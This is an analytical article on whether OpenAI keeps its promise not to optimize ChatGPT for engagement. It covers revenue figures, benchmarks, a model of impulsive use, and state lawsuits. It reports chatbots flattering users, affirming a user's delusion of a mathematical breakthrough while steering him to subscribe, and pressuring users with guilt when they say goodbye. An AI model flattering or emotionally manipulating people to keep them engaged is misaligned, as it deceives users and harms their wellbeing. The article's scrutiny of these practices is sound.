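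So far, OpenAI earns much less from ads than from subscriptions. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in early December 2026 that annualized ad revenue had reached $3 billion after a Cyber Monday spike, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Across 1.2 billion weekly users, that is $2.50 per user a year, compared with the $240 a Plus subscriber pays.

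OpenAI reportedly told investors that ads could bring in $53 billion in 2029, if ChatGPT had about 2.75 billion weekly users by the end of the decade. That would be roughly $19 per user, nearly eight times as much as now. OpenAI might reach that figure by charging advertisers more or by showing ads to more of the users already eligible. But reaching it would be easier if people also used ChatGPT more often, and the pressure on OpenAI's promise not to optimize for engagement will probably grow as the target years approach.

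### Growth, missed targets and a planned share sale

OpenAI has grown enormously since it restored GPT-4o, while falling short of several of its own goals.

| Measure | Second half of 2025 | February–March 2026 | Around early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users | 800 million | More than 900 million | About 1.2 billion |
| Paying subscribers | — | More than 50 million consumers and 9 million business users | More than 100 million, including business users |
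| Annualized revenue | $20 billion expected by year-end | About $24 billion | About $50 billion |
| Annualized ad revenue | None | $100 million | $3 billion |

The latest user and subscriber figures come from *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal warns that the February subscriber count covered only consumers. Adding the business users OpenAI reported at the time brings the February total to about 59 million, so the comparable increase is around 70%, less than the doubling in the headline numbers.

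At the end of July 2026, seven months after the original deadline, ChatGPT was still only about to reach a billion weekly users, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, as The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported, and then stopped growing. At the end of November, annualized revenue was about $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, adds that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

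OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, a person familiar with its finances told Forlini. But it plans to sell shares to the public in 2027, and investors will want to see growth. According to the research firm Sacra, OpenAI filed confidentially for the sale in June 2026, seeking a valuation above $1 trillion, and Altman later ruled out a listing in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. The Decoder had earlier reported other reasons for a delay, including volatile markets, and noted that ChatGPT's user numbers had stalled.

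OpenAI has already cited time spent in its pitch to investors. On 31 March 2026, about ten weeks after promising not to optimize for it, OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion in new funding at a valuation of $852 billion. It listed "total AI time spent" among ChatGPT's achievements, claiming four times as much as the next largest AI app and also four times as much as all others combined. Both figures can be right only if the smaller apps add almost nothing. OpenAI presented these and other numbers as a sign that AI was becoming part of everyday life.

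Reporting time spent to investors isn't the same as optimizing for it, so this doesn't break the January promise. But it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's August 2025 statement that it cared about whether people got what they came for, "instead of measuring success by time spent". If OpenAI believes that less time is often a sign that ChatGPT worked, it is odd to boast about four times as much time as its rivals. OpenAI probably reported the figure because investors see time spent as a sign of market leadership.

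Krueger's warning about training chatbots to keep people coming back applies to this whole period. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokesperson, responded to such concerns by saying the company builds ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals" and has made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. The October safety update supports the claim about safeguards. OpenAI has offered much less evidence that ChatGPT helps users thrive, and showing that would require knowing how people's lives go after months of use.

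Late in 2026, the hardest competition does not seem to be over warmth. Forlini reports that the poor reception of GPT-6.2 was partly to blame for the flat revenue, and the early tester she quotes preferred an Anthropic model for coding. Business customers supplied more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue in March, and the company expected them to supply as much as consumers by the end of the year. Programmers choosing between coding tools are unlikely to care much about warmth. This may relieve some of the pressure to make ChatGPT lovable, although advertising still depends on the hundreds of millions of people who use it for free.

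## How can an outsider check a promise not to optimize for engagement?

An outsider can more easily catch OpenAI breaking its promise than confirm that the company has kept it. The best evidence would be internal records of what training rewards, why the company chooses one version over another, and what managers ask their staff to achieve. Few of these are public. Usage figures can't replace them, because people can use a product more while valuing it less. Tests can show that a model behaves in ways likely to keep users, but not that anyone intended it to. State attorneys general can demand the records and have begun to do so, though the first state to sue relied mostly on press reports and published studies.

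### The records that would settle it

A promise not to optimize for time spent could apply to training, releases or business goals, and the evidence inside the company would be different for each.

| Record | What would count against the promise | What is public about ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards used in training | A reward for longer sessions or for getting the user to send another message | The kinds of signal OpenAI used in 2025, but not their weights |
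| Measures that decide a release | A version that won because people spent longer with it | A/B tests include "usage patterns", which OpenAI hasn't defined |
| Staff targets and bonuses | A goal or bonus for minutes per user | A reported goal of 5% more daily active users, and nothing about bonuses |
| Experiments in which the measures disagree | A habit of choosing more use over better results for users | No published results |

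An outsider could refute the promise with a single memo setting a target for minutes per user, but would need nearly complete records to confirm it. This is because a company could show an auditor its training rewards and leave out the dashboard its managers look at every morning.

The experiments would be the most informative, because they show what a company chooses when its goals conflict. Suppose OpenAI tried two versions on similar groups of users. A month later, 64% of version A's users say they got done what they came to do, compared with 60% of version B's. But only 42% of A's users come back on a typical day, compared with 45% of B's. Releasing A would mean accepting fewer daily users in exchange for better results.

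One such release would be encouraging, though a company could pick its best example. A list of every test in which the two measures disagreed, with the version OpenAI chose each time, would be much harder to skew. That test is stricter than OpenAI's promise, because OpenAI never promised to ignore return rate. To test the actual promise, the list would have to compare users' results with minutes spent in ChatGPT.

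The nearest public example is OpenAI's withdrawal of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The update had done better at getting users to return daily, but OpenAI withdrew it amid public mockery. OpenAI's decision in March 2026 to cut back GPT-5.3 Instant's teasers may be a better example, but the company published no figures on how the change affected use.

### Why usage figures can't settle it

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) present a mathematical model of people who want one thing on impulse and another on reflection. They introduce it with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. They had social media feeds in mind, but the model also helps with chatbots.

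In the model, a user looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos. For a chatbot, an item could be a reply. The user has two selves, an impulsive one and a considered one:

1. The considered self decides whether to open the product at all. It knows about the impulsive self and takes it into account.
2. Each item is worth v on average to the considered self, until that self has had enough. After each item there is a probability q that it still wants more.
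3. Every item also has a cost, W, which is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
4. After each item there is a probability p that the impulsive self takes over and goes straight on to the next one, even if the considered self has had enough. Otherwise, the considered self decides.

If the visit is worth starting, these assumptions give an average session of

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items.

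The first term counts the items the user wanted, and the second counts the ones the user went through after having had enough. The average value of a visit, after subtracting the cost of the user's time, is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

Raising q makes sessions longer and better. Raising p makes them longer and worse. Here are some invented values, with v = 2 and W = 1 throughout:

| Version | p | q | Items wanted | Items per session | Value of a visit |
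|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| More useful | 0.5 | 0.875 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Far more tempting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 14, if anyone opened it | −4 |

A company that saw only session length would rate the second and third versions equally, although one is worth seven times as much to its users. With the fourth version, the considered self would see that a visit does more harm than good and stop visiting. As the product becomes more tempting, engagement rises steadily and then collapses. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

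The company in the model wants to make people happy and has no advertising to sell, but it harms them anyway because it treats what they do as proof of what they want. So even if OpenAI's managers sincerely want ChatGPT to help people, choosing versions by how much people use them could make it worse for some users.

Higher engagement isn't always bad in the model either. The effect depends on how the company raises engagement and what kinds of content it can offer. Users gain if the easiest way to lengthen conversations is to give better explanations, but probably not if it is to flatter people or end each reply with a hook.

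The model partly supports OpenAI's preference for return rate over time spent. The considered self decides whether to visit, so a return visit is evidence that earlier visits were worthwhile, while an extra hour in one session is not. But a return visit shows only that visiting has some positive value, and people would keep coming back to both the useful version and the tempting one.

This defense of return rate also depends on the first assumption, which is least plausible for the users who raise the most concern. Someone who asks ChatGPT for reassurance every evening may open it on impulse. Their return visits would then be weak evidence of what they want on reflection, just as the length of their sessions is.

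One could also object that the model assumes people's considered judgments reflect what they really want. People can be too hard on themselves the morning after, and an evening of pleasant, pointless conversation isn't necessarily a mistake. How much people lose by spending time this way also varies. For someone who lives alone and has no plans, W may be close to zero, so that person loses little in a long session.

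A company can learn more by combining usage data with other evidence, and Kleinberg and colleagues show how even a small amount of that evidence could help. OpenAI could ask a random sample of users the next day whether they were glad to have spent the time on ChatGPT, then publish the answers separately for short and long sessions. People might not answer accurately, particularly if they were fond of the chatbot, but the results would still be more informative than another count of weekly users.

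### Tests of what the models do

Outsiders can also test a model by sending it messages and studying the replies. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) has 660 prompts designed to bring out six kinds of manipulative or harmful behavior. One of these, user retention, covers attempts to create a sense of friendship with the user, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is. Other AI models judge the replies.

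The researchers tested 14 models from five companies, including GPT-4o. Averaged over all six categories, the models showed the behavior in 48% of the conversations, but the rates varied a lot by model and category. One of Meta's Llama 3 models showed user-retention behavior in 97% of the relevant tests, so the problem is not confined to OpenAI. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how current models behave.

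The test is cheap to run, and anyone can repeat it when a new model comes out. But it covers only single replies, and a reply that claims friendship doesn't necessarily keep anyone talking. It also tests models through the API, without ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which may greatly affect how attached people become.

*Spiral-Bench*, which the developer Sam Paech released in August 2025, uses longer conversations. A second AI model plays a trusting, suggestible user for 20 turns, and a third checks the transcript for warning signs such as flattery and encouragement of delusions. The third model also credits protective behavior, such as disagreeing with the user or calming them down. In the early results GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o, which fits what OpenAI's clinicians later found.

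This is closer to the conversations that went badly wrong with GPT-4o, though 20 turns is short compared with weeks of daily use. A simulated user also can't become lonely or cancel dinner with a friend. *Spiral-Bench* mainly tests for sycophancy and delusion, so a model could get an excellent score and still end every reply with an invitation to continue.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) came closer to measuring what keeps people talking. It examined how several popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. The apps answered roughly two in five farewells with emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments, such replies kept people chatting, with up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained this better than enjoyment did. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues'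 model, in which people use a product more without valuing it more.

Even a clear result of this kind wouldn't prove that OpenAI intended the behavior, because a model can learn it from users' choices in training. It also wouldn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, which doesn't cover the product's effects.

Repeated tests could still put pressure on a company. If researchers sent the same goodbye messages to each new version of ChatGPT and published the results, OpenAI would know about any problem they found. If OpenAI then released several more versions with the same problem, outsiders would find it harder to believe that the company minded.

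### What other companies have promised

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has made a broader promise than OpenAI. Its constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, says Claude shouldn't flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance. It compares the right kind of engagement to the appeal of a trusted friend, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. In February 2026 Anthropic also said it would keep ads out of Claude. One reason it gave was that ads would create an incentive to get people to use Claude longer and return more often.

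The mention of return visits matters because OpenAI treats them as a sign of success. Anthropic's promise is also easier to keep because most of the company's revenue comes from businesses and developers. But it sells subscriptions to individuals too, so it gains if they become attached to Claude and keep paying. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's promise much better than OpenAI's, because neither company publishes its full training rewards or the results that decide its releases. In Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations, users gave higher ratings to potentially disempowering ones, which suggests that its models are subject to the same pressure.

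In November 2025, Anthropic said it would preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it had publicly released, for as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed. It acknowledged that some users value particular models and miss them when they're retired. But preserving a model's weights doesn't give users access to it, so the same commitment from OpenAI wouldn't have satisfied the people who wanted to keep talking to GPT-4o.

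Replika offers the closest precedent for GPT-4o's return. In February 2023 the company removed erotic roleplay from its app, and many users said their companions had become cold or were no longer the same. In late March, after weeks of protest, it let users go back to the earlier version, but only if they had joined before 1 February.

Like OpenAI, Replika gave a product back to existing customers who were grieving for it. Its financial motive was more obvious because its subscribers paid for companionship, including romance. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, has since argued that AI companions should be designed for human flourishing instead of engagement. Her company can pursue that goal without losing revenue only as long as people who are flourishing keep paying for an AI companion.

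Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, has taken steps that probably cost it more than a pledge would. It added a notice that appears after an hour of chatting, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company earns money from subscriptions and ads, so it had good reason to keep those users. But it was also facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers, so legal risk may have influenced the decision as much as principle did.

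When a company does something that loses it users, that is better evidence than a promise, even if its motives are mixed. By that standard, OpenAI's decision to shelve its erotic mode is stronger evidence than its statement about time spent.

### What state investigators have asked for

On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, as part of an investigation by a coalition of states. The subpoena covers user engagement and retention, advertising, and the handling of consumer and health data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). The coalition includes 42 attorneys general, according to Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026).

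The subpoena also covers sycophancy. A lawyer's newsletter, theinnovationattorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, connects this to the April 2025 GPT-4o update and calls the inclusion of sycophancy "not incidental". Stan reports that OpenAI said it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and would "engage constructively" with them. OpenAI also said it already had measures to protect users, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

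The subpoena is more likely than any other route open to outsiders to produce the relevant records. It covers retention, so it isn't limited to the measure that OpenAI has promised not to optimize for. But investigators don't have to publish what they receive, and the public may see only what a state quotes in a complaint or presents at trial.

A settlement could end the matter before then. Fortune reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. Meta also agreed to stronger protections for children. A similar settlement with OpenAI might improve ChatGPT without establishing why OpenAI designed it the way it did.

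### What Florida's complaint says about engagement

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, 11 days before the subpoena, so its complaint couldn't draw on anything OpenAI handed over in response. The complaint from the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people "hooked into conversations by any means, regardless of truth". It lists features that encourage compulsive and prolonged use among the allegedly unfair practices.

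A complaint sets out what a plaintiff hopes to prove, so its claims are only as strong as the evidence it cites for them.

| What Florida alleges | What the complaint cites |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT affirms what users say in order to draw them into longer conversations | A Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told people "yes" about ten times as often as "no" |
| Long conversations lead people to buy subscriptions | A magazine's account of one man, Allan Brooks |
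| Longer use gives OpenAI more training data and a higher market value | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety tests in 2024 to launch before Google's new model | Press reports quoting employees |
| GPT-4o was sycophantic | OpenAI's own admission in April 2025 |

None of the passages on engagement quotes an internal OpenAI document. Florida also says that it makes all its allegations "upon information and belief", except those about the defendants' public statements. This legal phrase means that Florida believes the claims but doesn't have direct knowledge of them.

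The Washington Post's ten-to-one ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because it could include many ordinary helpful replies, such as "yes" when someone asks whether ChatGPT can shorten an email. A better measure would count how often ChatGPT agreed with people who were wrong.

Brooks's case is more troubling. ChatGPT convinced him that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory further, and he bought one immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined the conversations and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

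This case shows how sycophancy can bring in revenue, even from someone who starts on the free plan. But we can't tell from one case how many people subscribe for such reasons, or whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT to sell subscriptions this way. The company's Model Spec has since ruled out upselling as a goal.

Florida's point about training data challenges Turley's claim that OpenAI has no reason to want longer conversations. By default, OpenAI can use people's chats to improve its models, so an extra hour of conversation gives it data it can use as well as computing costs. But ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and one more hour from someone who already talks to it every day probably adds very little to what OpenAI can learn.

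The complaint's main passage on GPT-4o covers its launch in May 2024. It alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. It quotes an employee who said the company had planned the launch party before knowing if the model was safe. If true, this shows that OpenAI put competition ahead of caution, but it doesn't explain why the company brought the model back in August 2025.

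Elsewhere, Florida's complaint does quote private records that had already become public. In one email, Jan Leike, who led a safety team, told the board that OpenAI was putting product and revenue first. In memos, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, accused Altman of lying. The complaint also quotes the diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who wondered what would get him to $1 billion. The diary became public through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against the company. None of these quotations concerns ChatGPT's metrics, but the diary shows that a lawsuit can expose records outsiders would not otherwise have seen.

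### The suits of October and November

The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October also argue that it made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix note that the states present sycophancy as evidence of an effort to manipulate users and build dependency, much as earlier suits did with social media features.

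The eight lawsuits are not eight independent investigations, since the states share lawyers and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. The states also mainly allege that ChatGPT was unsafe, and they cite engagement as part of the reason.

According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and listed break reminders among its safeguards. It added that no system can be perfect and that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The reply is about safety, especially for teenagers. The break reminders are relevant to how long people use ChatGPT, but they don't rebut the charge that OpenAI made it agreeable to keep people talking.

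Texas sued OpenAI on 23 October. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that the state accuses the company of releasing a chatbot that is addictive to children. Parts of the petition match Florida's almost word for word, and both allege that ChatGPT pretends to have human emotions "to earn the trust and further engagement of its users" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access*, 2026). The Texas suit adds legal pressure but no new evidence on this point.

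California followed on 16 November, bringing the number of states suing OpenAI to at least 11. Its suit is mainly about a different danger. It alleges that OpenAI developed advanced AI without adequate safeguards (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026) and made deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

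The states' claims about engagement remain allegations. Bot Mutiny noted that no court had ruled on Texas's claims when the state sued. The other October suits had been filed only nine days earlier.

Most of these cases rest on consumer protection law, which forbids companies to deceive customers, so the exact wording of OpenAI's promise could matter in court. A state could argue that the August 2025 statement misled people if internal records showed a target for minutes per user. But if the records showed only a target for daily active users, OpenAI could reply that it had openly said it pays attention to return visits.

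For GPT-4o, the most revealing records would come from the five days between its removal and its return to the main menu. OpenAI may have estimated how many subscribers would cancel, or compared the renewal rates of GPT-4o's fans and other customers. If Altman saw an estimate before he promised to bring the model back, that would be strong evidence that revenue influenced him. If nobody had made one, it would be more plausible that he was hurrying to repair a bad launch.
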